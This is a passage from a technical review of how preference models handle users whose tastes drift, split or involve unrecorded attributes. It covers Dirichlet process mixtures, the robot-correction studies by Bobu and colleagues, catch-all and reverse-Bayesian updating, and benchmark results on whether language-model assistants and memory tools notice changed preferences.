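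This happens because the prior barely penalizes setting one user apart. With $\alpha = 1$ and 100 users, the probability that all of them belong to one type is 1/100, and the probability that exactly one of them, whoever it is, has a separate type is 1/99. The two stay almost equal however many users arrive. Putting one person in a separate type also barely changes how well the model fits, and in a large population some people always look a little unusual. Adding up the ways to set one person apart shows that the probability of a single type can't stay above 74% as users arrive, and including larger splits shows that it falls to 0.

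A longer paper by the same statisticians, *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), shows that the posterior also fails to settle on the right number of groups for many other kinds of data, including binomial counts such as how many times out of ten a user chose the short answer. In a simulation with four groups, the model produced four large clusters and often a few tiny extra ones. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) generalises the result further.

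Miller and Harrison attribute this problem to people misusing the Dirichlet process by reading the number of clusters as the number of real groups. The process works very well for forecasting, because an extra type with a tiny share hardly changes the predictive probability. In many cases, the model's overall distribution of observations converges to the true one nearly as fast as any method could. The film ratings are consistent with this, since knowing the number of groups in advance didn't improve the forecasts. In the simulations where the method found three groups, it assigned users to them as accurately as a model fixed at three.

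So an assistant that only forecasts choices can tolerate a few spurious types. The count matters more if someone acts on it, for example by building and certifying a separate exoskeleton policy for each type. Miller and Harrison suggest putting a prior directly on the number of types. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) explains that this converges to the right number if the data determine the mixture uniquely. One can also keep the Dirichlet process and learn $\alpha$ from the data. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (2022) shows that this can give the right count under certain conditions, although Miller and Harrison had conjectured that it could still fail.

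These guarantees assume that the population consists of a fixed number of types and that the model describes each type correctly. Miller and Harrison expect errors in the model to severely affect the estimated number of types, and such errors seem unavoidable when modeling preferences. If people's liking for short answers varies continuously, there is no correct number of types, and a model that allows little variation within a type will add more types as data accumulate.

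### Types that appear, drift and die out

According to *Streaming Inference for Infinite Non-Stationary Clustering* (2022), a model of groups that change over time must add groups when the data require them, forecast which groups are likely next, and revise what it has learned about each group. The Chinese restaurant process does only the first two. It also never phases out a type, so a type with 39 members keeps its weight of 39 even if no similar user has appeared for years.

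Ahmed and Xing (2008), in *Dynamic Non-Parametric Mixture Models and The Recurrent Chinese Restaurant Process*, proposed a version that handles all three. It divides time into periods, such as quarters, and makes a type's popularity depend on its recent members. In the form that *Efficient Online Inference for Infinite Evolutionary Cluster models* (2017) gives, with the decay written as a discount factor $\lambda$, a user in period $t$ has

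$$P(\text{type } k) \propto \sum_{j=0}^{J}\lambda^{j}\,n_{k,t-j}, \qquad P(\text{new type}) \propto \alpha,$$

where $n_{k,t-j}$ is the number of type $k$ users $j$ periods ago, counting only those who have already arrived in the current period. The model ignores anything more than $J$ periods old. From one period to the next, each surviving type's preferences take a small random step, as in the random walk for a single user.

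Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $J$ is 3, and a type has 40 users in the first quarter, 10 in the second and none afterwards. At the start of the fourth quarter, its weight is 10 × 0.25 + 40 × 0.125 = 7.5. A quarter later its weight is 1.25, so with $\alpha = 1$ the type is only slightly more likely than a new one. By the sixth quarter its weight is zero and the type is dead. If someone with the same tastes arrives after that, the model has to learn those tastes again. A longer window would avoid this but would keep more old types alive.

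This version treats each period's users as new arrivals, which suits a public website better than an assistant with regular users. *A Dynamic Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for the Partisan Realignment* (2025), which studies civil rights issues in the US House of Representatives, follows the same units over time. Each unit either stays in its previous cluster or is reassigned by the restaurant rule, and a *stickiness* parameter controls how often it stays. If an assistant's users keep their type nine times in ten, a type A user in the earlier example has a 3.9% chance of becoming type B in the next period and a 0.1% chance of starting a new type. A model like this can separate changes in the mix caused by people changing type from those caused by newcomers.

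### Drift or a new type

Once types can drift, a user who fits none of them might belong to a new type or to an old one that has moved. The model compares the old type's forecast, which centres on its last known preference and widens with time, with the new type's forecast, which comes from the base distribution and is wide from the start. *Dynamic Clustering via Asymptotics of the Dependent Dirichlet Process Mixture* (2013) shows that the update for a type that reappears after an absence behaves like a Kalman filter.

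Suppose an assistant has 99 users of one type. Their utility gap between short and long answers averages 2, which means they choose the short answer 88% of the time. Members' gaps vary around the average with a variance of 0.25, and a new type's average gap has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 4. A quarter later, a user arrives who has made so many choices that their rate of choosing short answers is known exactly. The table shows the rate below which this user is more likely to belong to a new type than to the old one.

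| Assumed drift variance per quarter | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48% | 56% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 49% | 60% |
| 1 | 7% | 15% | 33% |

A user who takes the short answer 45% of the time could therefore belong to either type, depending on two numbers the designer chose. The assumed drift has the larger effect here, and if it is too high, the model can assign people with nearly opposite tastes to the old type.

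Suppose a type's average gap falls by 0.3 every quarter, so that after thirteen quarters its members take the short answer 13% of the time instead of 88%. If a hundred of them use the assistant each quarter, the model can track each change. With $\alpha = 1$, the odds that a typical user belongs to the old type rather than a new one are always at least 300 to 1, whether the drift variance is 0.1 or 0.01. The model therefore reports one type throughout, even though its members now want the opposite of what they wanted at the start.

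If the type moves as before but the assistant sees nobody of this type until the thirteenth quarter, the first user to arrive has a 65% probability of belonging to the old type with a drift variance of 0.1, but only about one in a million with 0.01. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 10 lowers the 65% to 16%. These figures assume that the type keeps its full weight. Under Ahmed and Xing's process, a window shorter than the gap would have removed the type, and the model would have to treat it as new. Whether the model labels the type old or new therefore depends on how often the assistant observed it as well as on how far it moved.

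*A type that splits in two.* Suppose half of a hundred users come to like short answers more and the other half less. If these users are grouped from scratch with $\alpha = 1$, the prior probability of a single type is about $10^{30}$ times that of this particular even split. The users' choices can outweigh this, because a single shared average now fits them less well. Two types become more likely than one once the halves' utility gaps differ by about 1.2, for example when one half takes the short answer 93% of the time and the other 80%.

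Setting the concentration parameter anywhere between 0.1 and 10 moves the boundary of 1.2 by less than 0.03, because the evidence comes from a hundred people rather than one. The assumed scatter within a type matters much more, and raising its variance from 0.25 to 1 doubles the boundary to about 2.4. Drift matters mainly for deciding which half continues the old type. If one half has stayed put and drift is slow, that half continues it. If both have moved equally far in opposite directions, there is little basis for choosing, and the choice makes little difference to the model's forecasts. Ahmed and Xing's process has no event for a split, so a split can only be represented as an old type that survived and a new one that happened to appear nearby.

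For the user with the six unusual answers, the probability of a new type is 86% with $\alpha = 1$, 38% with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 98% with $\alpha = 10$. Drift can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose types A and B may have moved since the model last observed them, and allowing for this raises the probability of each answer from 0.1 to 0.2 under type A and from 0.2 to 0.3 under type B. With $\alpha = 1$, the probability of a new type then falls to 33% and the probability of type B rises to 59%.

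More answers from the same person would soon show whether their preferences are unusual, but not whether anyone else shares them. A hierarchical model could describe this person as an extreme member of type B. Until a similar user appears, the assistant can forecast this person's choices from their own record and the base distribution, without changing its forecasts for other users.

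## Preferences the model has no way to express

The user with the six unusual answers had a new combination of tastes, but the model already had a question for each taste, so a new type needed only new probabilities. The problem is harder when a user cares about something the model doesn't record. Suppose an assistant describes every answer only by its length and tone, and a user begins to care about privacy and wants answers that don't use the personal details the assistant has stored. If two answers have the same length and tone, the model gives each a probability of one half, although this user would choose the private one nearly every time. Adding types doesn't help, even if their number is unlimited as in a Dirichlet process, because every type is still a pattern of preferences about length and tone.

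The model's inference about length depends on how privacy and length are related in the options offered. Suppose the assistant always offers a short and a long version, exactly one of which is private, and the user always picks the private one. If the private version is short half the time, the user picks short answers half the time, and the model infers that they don't care about length. But they may still prefer short answers when both versions are private.

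Suppose a user always picks the more private version of an answer and doesn't care about length. If the private version is short 80% of the time, the user picks the short one 80% of the time. After 100 choices, the model's posterior is Beta(81,21), which puts high probability on a preference for short answers that the user doesn't have. The model's forecasts are accurate on average, so nothing seems wrong until a software update starts putting personal details into the short versions too.

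### Corrections that a robot can't explain

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), an early study of this problem, used a robot arm that learns from being pushed. In its opening example, a person pushes the arm because she wants it to stay further away from her. The robot's model includes distance to the table but not distance to people. The push also changes the arm's height, so the robot wrongly learns to move closer to the table.

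The remedy relies on people not wasting effort. Someone who wanted the arm nearer the table would have pushed it straight down. The robot therefore works out the gentlest push $u^*$ that would have changed its known features by the same amount and compares it with the actual push $u$. From the difference it estimates how noisy the person's behaviour is. In terms of the temperature $\tau$ from the choice rule, the estimate is

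$$\frac{1}{\tau} = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, seven for an arm with seven joints. Take a push of strength 5. If a push of 4.9 would have had the same effect on the known features, $1/\tau$ is about 3.5, and the correction makes sense as a comment on those features. If a push of 1 would have been enough, $1/\tau$ is about 0.15, and the person probably meant something else.

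To interpret these values, the experimenters collected sample pushes for which they knew what each person was trying to correct. From these the robot gets a probability $p$ that a new push concerns a feature it knows. It then changes its list of feature weights $w$ by

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha\,p\,\Delta\Phi,$$

where $\Delta\Phi$ is the change the push made to the known features and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. (The weights describe a cost that the robot tries to keep low, hence the minus sign.) The standard method is the special case $p = 1$, which treats every push as a comment on a known feature.

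Bobu and colleagues tested both methods with 12 people and a robot arm that carried a cup either too high above the table or at the wrong angle. Each error occurred once with the relevant feature in the robot's model and once without it. The cautious method left the robot's movements significantly closer to the desired ones when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), but the methods didn't differ significantly when it was present. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious method.

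Participants didn't rate the cautious robot as better at the task or at understanding what they wanted. This is expected, because ignoring a correction preserves what the robot has already learned without teaching it the missing preference. The experimenters also showed participants which movement to aim for, so the study tested how well the robot handled assigned goals rather than their own preferences.

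A longer paper, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), reports the same user study and adds an experiment in which people guided the arm through a whole movement. The robot knew three features: efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. It kept a joint posterior over 19 ways of weighting them and nine levels of $1/\tau$. If the most probable level of $1/\tau$ is below a threshold for every weighting, none of the robot's hypotheses explains the movement, and the robot can stop and ask.

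Twelve people first moved a cup while keeping it away from the laptop. Ten of the 12 movements gave high confidence in the correct weighting. The participants then kept the cup away from their own bodies instead. The robot had no feature for distance from a person's body, and confidence was low under every weighting.

The method failed when the missing feature was correlated with a known one. From a different starting position, some of the movements that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. Concluding that someone prefers brevity when they actually want privacy is the same error.

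Confidence can also be low when the robot has the right feature. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the distance at every moment, so the ideal movement brings the cup down to the table at once and keeps it there. People lowered it gradually, so a single movement looked like a poor attempt. Data from all 12 people did identify the feature. Bobu and colleagues add that their method can't tell a missing feature from a wrong model of human error, and that detection gets harder as the hypothesis space grows, since some hypothesis will fit almost any single movement.

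Both papers are mainly about detecting that something is missing from the model. The 2018 paper says that a robot should ideally identify the missing feature and add it, and the 2020 paper suggests switching to a richer set of hypotheses when confidence is low. Either step requires assigning probabilities to hypotheses that weren't in the model before, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what those probabilities should be.

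### A reserve for unlisted hypotheses

Philosophers of science have studied this problem because scientists keep thinking of new theories. One old proposal is to include a *catch-all*, a hypothesis that stands for every possibility the model does not list. A new hypothesis then gets its probability from the catch-all.

Suppose an assistant gives hypothesis A a probability of 0.6, hypothesis B 0.3 and the catch-all 0.1. Its designer thinks of a new hypothesis C and moves 0.06 from the catch-all to C. The catch-all falls to 0.04, and A is still twice as probable as B. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, defend a rule of this kind, which they call *open-minded Bayesianism*. The rule keeps the ratios among the old hypotheses and allows evidence to support C even if it arrived before anyone had thought of C.

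To see the effect of old evidence, suppose these numbers are the probabilities before the user has made any choices. Suppose also that the user's record is four times as probable under A as under B, and 100 times as probable under C as under A. Among the three named hypotheses, C then has a probability of about 90%, A about 9% and B about 1%. The odds of A against B are 8 to 1, the same as they would have been without C.

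Wenmackers and Romeijn describe a food inspector who tests five dishes in a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. All five tests are positive, which is 3.2 million times more probable in a careless kitchen than in a careful one. But even in a careless kitchen the probability is only about 1 in 3,000, so she considers a third hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated and always turn positive. If the three hypotheses start out equally probable, the same five tests make contaminated strips 3,125 times more probable than a careless kitchen.

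The example with 0.1 in reserve simplifies their proposal, because they decline to give the catch-all a definite probability. They argue that nobody can say how well "none of the above" fits the evidence, since it has no content of its own. Most of the time, their reasoner uses only probabilities conditional on the named hypotheses. In the example, these are 67% for A and 33% for B. Once C is added, they become 62.5% for A, 31.25% for B and 6.25% for C.

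Leaving the reserve undefined also avoids a problem that worried the philosopher John Earman, which is that later hypotheses would start with too little probability to compete with earlier ones. If the reserve is 0.1 and each new hypothesis takes 60% of what is left, the tenth starts at about 1 in 64,000. But with an undefined reserve, the model no longer gives a probability that all its named hypotheses are wrong, and an assistant needs that probability to decide when to ask the user a question.

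Under the robot's lowest-confidence hypotheses, behaviour is nearly random. This suggests adding a catch-all hypothesis as a practical compromise. It would give every choice an even chance, as the unknown type did for the six unusual answers. Suppose the assistant gives the catch-all a prior of 0.1, and that users choose the short answer 80% of the time under A and 20% of the time under B. If a user who now cares only about privacy chooses five short and five long answers, the catch-all's probability rises to 51%. Ten more choices split the same way raise it to 91%.

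The compromise has the same weakness as the robot's method. If eight of the first ten choices are short because the private version is usually short, A explains them well, and the probability of the catch-all falls from 10% to about 2%.

### When old conclusions should change

Economists call the rule of keeping the old ratios *reverse Bayesianism*. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed it for people who become aware of new possibilities. If $P$ gives the probabilities before and $P^+$ those after, the rule requires

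$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)}$$

for any two incompatible basic claims $A$ and $B$ that the person already had in mind. The rule seems reasonable because merely thinking of C doesn't seem to be evidence for A or for B.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that rationality doesn't generally require you to keep the relative probabilities of old possibilities fixed when you become aware of new ones. In one of their examples, you wonder whether tonight's film at the local cinema is a thriller or a comedy. You then realize that a film's language can be simple or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose a film with simple language, which you associate with thrillers. You should now find a thriller more probable relative to a comedy than before, although you have only thought of a new way to divide up the possibilities.

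Steele and Stefánsson consider the reply that you should have reached this conclusion already, so the example only shows you correcting sloppy reasoning. They answer that you had most of what you needed for the inference but lacked a necessary link. Another reply splits the change into two steps: first your awareness grows while the ratios stay the same, and then you learn something. They reject this as artificial because nothing in the example prompts the second step.

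The case against keeping the ratios is stronger for a preference model, because a new attribute can explain choices the model has already counted as evidence. Suppose the assistant considers it equally likely that the user prefers short answers and picks them 80% of the time, or prefers long answers and picks short ones 20% of the time. If the user then picks the short answer in eight of ten choices, the odds become 4,096 to 1 that the user prefers short answers.

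The designer then notices that the long version used the user's personal details in those eight cases, and the short version used them in the other two. The user chose the version without personal details all ten times. Before looking at the choices, the designer would have put the probability that this user cares about privacy at 10%, whatever their taste in length. Someone who cares about privacy chooses the version without personal details 95% of the time, regardless of length.

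With this attribute in the model, the ten choices give a probability of 95% that the user cares about privacy. They then provide almost no evidence about length, so the odds in favour of a taste for short answers fall from 4,096 to 1 to 1.1 to 1. If the next two versions are both private, the model forecasts a 51% chance that the user will choose the short one, whereas an assistant that kept the old odds would forecast 80%.

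This example doesn't refute Wenmackers and Romeijn's version of the rule. Their hypotheses are complete rules for the probability of each observation, such as "takes the short answer 80% of the time, whatever else differs". The ratio between that rule and its opposite is still 4,096 to 1 once the model includes privacy, though both have become improbable compared with the rules that mention privacy. The ratio between the broader claims "likes short answers" and "likes long answers" collapses, because each claim now covers people who chose for a different reason. Steele and Stefánsson allow that reverse Bayesianism may be defensible for mutually inconsistent theories.

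A designer can therefore keep the ratios among exact choice rules but should recompute every summary of what the user likes, including the ones an assistant uses, such as "prefers short answers".

The calculation assumes that the user cared about privacy throughout. If they began to care only last month, their earlier choices are still good evidence about length. To find out when they began to care, the designer can look at cases in which the short version used personal details. If the user chose it until last month and has refused it since, the designer should keep the old estimate for length and add a changepoint for privacy.

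### Giving a probability to the unknown

Other philosophers share Wenmackers and Romeijn's view that a catch-all can't have a sensible probability. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) traces this view through several decades of philosophy and argues that it is wrong. She defends orthodox Bayesianism, in which the space of possibilities stays the same whatever a person has thought of so far. On this view a catch-all is always present, and becoming aware of C means drawing a finer distinction inside it, as in the step that divided 0.1 into 0.06 and 0.04.

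The argument against catch-alls is that we can't judge how probable a hypothesis is without knowing its content. De Canson replies that we can still know a good deal about such a hypothesis. Someone who has received a wrapped book may have thought only of novels and poetry. If the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, "something else" may be the best guess. She adds that ordinary hypotheses can be just as hard to judge. A person who knows nothing about the friend's taste may have no idea whether a novel is more likely than a book of poems.

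Her point applies well to preference models, because a designer can count past failures. If 12 of the last 200 users turned out to care about something the model didn't record, 6% is a reasonable starting probability that the next user will too. The count may be too low, since it leaves out users whose concerns nobody discovered. The designer also still needs a forecast for the catch-all, such as the even chance used above, because the count doesn't show which answer such a user will choose.

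Other philosophers have asked whether the standard arguments for Bayes' rule also determine how to respond to a new hypothesis. Richard Pettigrew, whom de Canson lists among the critics of reverse Bayesianism, concludes that they constrain the response only weakly. For example, one argument is that if you plan to depart from Bayes' rule, a bookmaker who knows your plan can sell you a series of bets on which you will lose money whatever happens. But you can't plan a response to a hypothesis you haven't thought of, and the bookmaker can't write a bet on it in advance. So the argument doesn't settle whether C should get 0.06, 0.01 or 0.09.

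De Canson also notes that Pettigrew and others think whether reverse Bayesianism holds depends on how one represents the growth in awareness. The privacy example supports this view, since the ratio stays the same under one description of the hypotheses but not under another.

### Hypotheses made to fit the past

An ordinary Bayesian whose list of hypotheses includes the true one will, under standard conditions, end up with forecasts that match the truth. Open-minded Bayesianism can lose this guarantee if it allows a free choice of starting probability and also counts old evidence in full. This can happen even if the true hypothesis was on the list from the start.

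Suppose hypothesis A is true and the user chooses at random, taking the short answer 80% of the time. After the user has taken 80 short and 20 long answers, someone proposes a new hypothesis that the user was always going to make these exact 100 choices in this order and will take only long answers from now on. The new hypothesis gives these choices a probability of 1, while A gives them about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. Even if the new hypothesis has a prior probability of one in ten billion and A has a prior of 0.6, the new hypothesis ends up about 900 billion times as probable as A.

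The next short answer refutes it. But somebody can then propose another hypothesis that fits all the choices so far, and the same thing happens again. If such proposals keep coming, the forecasts never settle on A.

The error is in the starting probability, which ignores how many alternatives the hypothesis was selected from after the choices were seen. There are about $10^{30}$ possible sequences of 100 choices, and they can't all have a probability of one in ten billion. If the designer had divided the reserve of 0.1 among them before seeing any choices, the matching sequence would have started with a probability so low that A would still be about a billion times more probable.

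One repair is to give each new hypothesis a share of the reserved probability and judge it only by choices made after its introduction. A hypothesis that merely fits the earlier choices then has no advantage. If all new hypotheses draw on one limited reserve, their starting shares must shrink over time, so later ones can disturb the forecasts less unless they predict well.

The repair discards the ten old choices that revealed the user's interest in privacy, but it doesn't take many new choices to make up for them. If the probability of privacy starts at 6% and the user keeps taking the private version, it reaches 50% after about six new choices and 95% after about 13, assuming the private version is still the short one 80% of the time. The food inspector would likewise have to test a few more dishes, or try her strips on something she knows is clean.

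### What a learner can do in practice

Monitoring how well the model predicts can show that all its hypotheses fit badly, which the posterior can't. The penalty for each choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If the model forecasts an 80% chance of a short answer and that forecast is accurate, the average penalty should be about 0.50. If the user starts choosing short and long answers equally often, it rises to 0.92. The increase shows that something has changed, but that could be the user's taste in length.

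The alarm also stops too early, because once the model has adjusted to a forecast of 50%, its penalty is 0.69, exactly the expected penalty for a user who doesn't care about length. As a second check, the designer could train a predictor on the full text of the answers and compare its forecasts with those from length and tone, using choices that weren't used to train either model. If the full-text predictor's forecasts are clearly better, the list of attributes is probably missing something.

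The designer can reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, based on past failures, to keep the assistant from becoming certain of the best hypothesis on a bad list. This works best when the missing attributes are unrelated to the recorded ones. When they are related, the designer has to vary the options. For example, if the assistant offers short and long versions that are equally private, it can no longer mistake a privacy concern for a preference about length.

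*Re-examining old choices under the new attribute* is the quickest way to find out which earlier conclusions were wrong, but an irrelevant attribute can match the choices by chance. One that varies at random has a 1 in 512 chance of lining up perfectly with ten choices, in one direction or the other. A designer who checks 50 such attributes has a 9% chance of finding at least one perfect match, and one who checks 500 has a 62% chance. To reduce this risk, the designer can search for the attribute in one half of the record and test it on the other half. If the user's preferences may have changed recently, both halves should include recent choices.

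The assistant can ask the user to make new choices, which are most informative where the hypotheses disagree. In the privacy example, it could offer only pairs in which the short version uses personal details. Four such choices would raise the probability of the privacy hypothesis from 6% to above 95%, while the usual mixture of pairs would take about 13. This works only once somebody has thought of privacy. Until then, it is more useful to ask the user an open question about why they rejected an answer than to offer another pair, because the user can name an attribute missing from the model.

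## How well language-model assistants notice a changed preference

Most language-model assistants work from the text of earlier conversations, or from notes that a memory tool has extracted from them, and don't compute a posterior. The model itself stays the same. NS-DPO and PEARL are exceptions, since they retrain a model on dated or recent feedback. An assistant with a hundred saved conversations has no estimate like the short-answer assistant's 0.79 and its interval, so researchers have to infer from its answers whether it has updated.

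A language model may still do something close to Bayesian updating as it reads. Polson and colleagues explain that predicting the next word can amount to averaging over hidden possibilities about what produced the text, weighted by how well each fits the text so far. Real language models only partly pass tests of this behavior. For example, their predictions depend on the order of the examples in the prompt, while the predictions of a model that assumes fixed preferences never do. When a person's preferences change, order should affect an assistant's predictions, but only by giving later evidence more weight.

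### Six months of conversation

HorizonBench tests whether models notice changed preferences. Li and colleagues calibrated it with their 13-week survey. Its November 2026 version has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation averaging about 4,300 turns. Language models wrote the conversations from a record of what each user wanted at the time. Some life events change two to five of a user's preferences at once. The user mentions the event without stating the new preferences, though later conversations in some histories do express them.

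In one example, a restaurant owner going through a breakup likes replies that tell stories, but after several events in her life she prefers step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost, and the model must choose among five replies: a story, a three-step plan, a series of questions, some quick tips and a few words of sympathy. The correct choice is the plan, which fits her current preference, while the story fits her old one. About 59% of the test questions concern a changed preference like this one, and the rest concern one that stayed the same.

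Li and colleagues tested 25 models on the full set. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, getting 52.8% right, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. On average, the models got 25.1% right when the preference had changed and 27.9% when it hadn't. All 25 did worse on changed preferences, but the gap is small, so most of their errors would probably have happened even if the preferences hadn't changed.

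If errors on changed preferences were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, 25% would be the outdated one. The average was 29.2%, and every model tested was above 25%. However, this excess depends heavily on which language model wrote the conversations. The outdated reply made up 38.2% of errors for users written by OpenAI's o3, but 25.7% for those written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% for those written by Gemini 3 Flash. So on about three quarters of the questions, the models chose the outdated reply about as often as they chose each of the other wrong replies on average.

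The models also made poor use of repeated evidence. In about two thirds of the histories, the new preference came up more often than the old one. With users written by o3, the models scored 20.8% on average when the new preference came up more often and 34.4% when the old one did. The pattern was similar for users written by Claude and slightly reversed for those written by Gemini. The two groups contain different questions, which may differ in difficulty, but a learner that counted evidence should have done better when the new preference came up more often.

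### One sentence that states the change

A model can fail because it can't find the relevant conversations among thousands of turns, or because it finds them and draws the wrong conclusion. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences and cut each history down to the relevant conversations. They then added one sentence in which the user says that their preference changed after the event and names the new preference. They ran this test on two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

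| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and the added sentence | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't improve accuracy, but the added sentence raised it by 22 percentage points for one model and 11 for the other. Both models therefore had trouble inferring the change, even when given all the evidence.

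The sentence might have helped only by repeating a word from the correct reply. Li and colleagues checked this on 195 of the questions with a paraphrase that never names the new preference. The paraphrase still raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 16.9 points, while an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox made no difference. For Gemini 4 Argon, the paraphrase added 6.7 points and the irrelevant sentence added 4.6, so part of the model's gain may have nothing to do with learning about the change. GPT-6 Astra missed half the questions even after the user had stated the new preference outright, so failing to infer the change can't be its only problem.

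In this sample, both models favoured the outdated reply much more strongly than the 25 models in the full set did. With the full history, that reply made up about 41% of GPT-6 Astra's errors and 53% of Gemini 4 Argon's.

### Why search and notes didn't help

Many assistants search the history for relevant passages instead of reading all of it. When Li and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 only the ten turns that best matched the question, its accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40% and 42%, depending on the search method. With the ten most recent turns, its accuracy was 42.8%. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while a random draw of the same size would have found it for 22.1%. A conversation about a restaurant fire shares few words with a request for confidence before a debate, so searching for similar text won't connect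 them.

Replacing the conversations with notes did not improve results. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% using Mem0, a tool that extracts memories as conversations arrive, and 19.3% reading the full history. This is a weak test of Mem0, because GPT-4.1 was already at the level of guessing with the full history. The last row of the table is stronger evidence. The models wrote up to 400 words of notes on the relevant conversations and were told to record any preference that had changed and why. Both did worse with these notes than with the conversations themselves. A model that misses a change while reading will leave it out of its notes, and the notes lose details that might have revealed the change later.

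### How far to trust the scores

Li and colleagues kept a question only if five models, shown the current conversation so far and only some of the earlier ones, all answered it wrongly. Only 9.4% of the 45,006 candidates passed. About 33% would have passed if the models had been guessing at random, so they could often pick the right reply from this partial history. In most of the remaining questions, the reply that looks best is wrong, so a model that ignores the history and picks that reply will do worse than one that guesses. That explains how ten models could score below chance. When the filter required only three of the five models to be wrong, the average score rose to 38.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7%. So 52.8% is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure how often an assistant would get a real user's preferences wrong.

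A life event may also be consistent with more than one new preference. A restaurant fire, for example, could make someone want practical plans or more sympathy. To check this, Li and colleagues gave three people the old preference and the user's side of the conversation about the event, and asked which of five preferences the user now had. The majority chose the intended preference on 87% of 60 questions, and on 83% of the 36 where the event was the only evidence. On the 42 questions where all three people chose the intended preference, the 25 models averaged only 29.9%, so ambiguity explains little of their failure.

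But the annotators had an easier job than the models, because they knew which preference and which event to consider. The language model that wrote the event had also designed it to change that preference, which isn't true of real events. In the human survey, 17.5% of events counted as changing preferences, and those events changed fewer than half of the six ratings on average, so a given preference had only about an 8% chance of changing in this way. Starting from 8%, an assistant would need evidence about twelve times as probable under a change as under no change to conclude that a change was more likely than not. With most real users, an assistant that hears about a life event and keeps the old preference for now would be right.

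The benchmark therefore gives good evidence that the tested models often miss changes that people can infer when pointed to the right conversation. It also gives good evidence that searching for similar text doesn't solve this. The evidence that models in general favor outdated preferences is weaker, because among the 25 models it comes largely from the users written by o3. The two newer models favored outdated preferences much more strongly, but they were tested on only 200 questions.

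### When a memory is no longer true

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests a broader kind of change, in which a later remark makes an earlier memory invalid without contradicting it. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day and later mentions a broken leg. The test has 400 such scenarios, with three questions about each. In this example, the first question asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumes that they do, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bike they ride every day. The third is an ordinary request, such as one for a weekly commuting plan, that mentions neither the bike nor the leg.

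| System | Direct question | Question that assumes the old state | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the nine language models, at 55.2% overall. It usually identified an outdated memory when asked about it directly, but answered as if the memory were still true when the question assumed so. When the two remarks concerned the same thing, such as where the user lives, it answered 92% of the direct questions correctly and 30% of those that assumed the old state.

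LightMem, the best of five existing memory tools, has a different weakness from the search methods on HorizonBench. It retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions, but the answer was still wrong in 56% of those cases. When a new conversation arrived, LightMem often retrieved the old memory it conflicted with, but marked only 3.3% of those old memories for updating. It kept the rest alongside the new ones, with nothing to show which were current.

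When a new conversation arrives, CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, uses a language model to check each old memory that might be affected. The model keeps the memory, marks it as stale, replaces it, or records that the current state is unknown. This greatly improved GPT-4o mini's answers to questions with a false assumption, but ordinary requests remained difficult. *PACMI* (2026) proposes a related system that tracks which memories depend on which others and keeps stale ones as historical records. Keeping them fits Katsuno and Mendelzon's idea of an update, in which the old entry was correct when it was written.

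However, a user who breaks a leg may still enjoy cycling as much as before, and an assistant that deleted this preference would be wrong once the leg had healed. Every scenario in STALE also contains a real change, so a system isn't penalized for treating all old memories as suspect. Some of the expected inferences rest on thin evidence. In one scenario, a user who had grown used to life in Portland mentions finding a scorpion in their boot during a spell of dry heat. The system is supposed to conclude that they no longer live there, though they could be on holiday.

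*From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduces Memora, a test with histories lasting a week, a month or a quarter and a score that penalises reliance on outdated memories. Four language models frequently reused obsolete information, and six memory agents did only slightly better. These results, like those from HorizonBench and STALE, show that storing more of the past isn't enough.

### Treating a passing remark as a lasting change

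An assistant can also overreact, for example by saving "prefers long answers" because of one request before an exam. None of these tests measures overreaction directly. HorizonBench comes closest because it includes unchanged preferences, which a model would get wrong if it assumed every event changed everything. However, its published results don't show how many errors came from overreacting.

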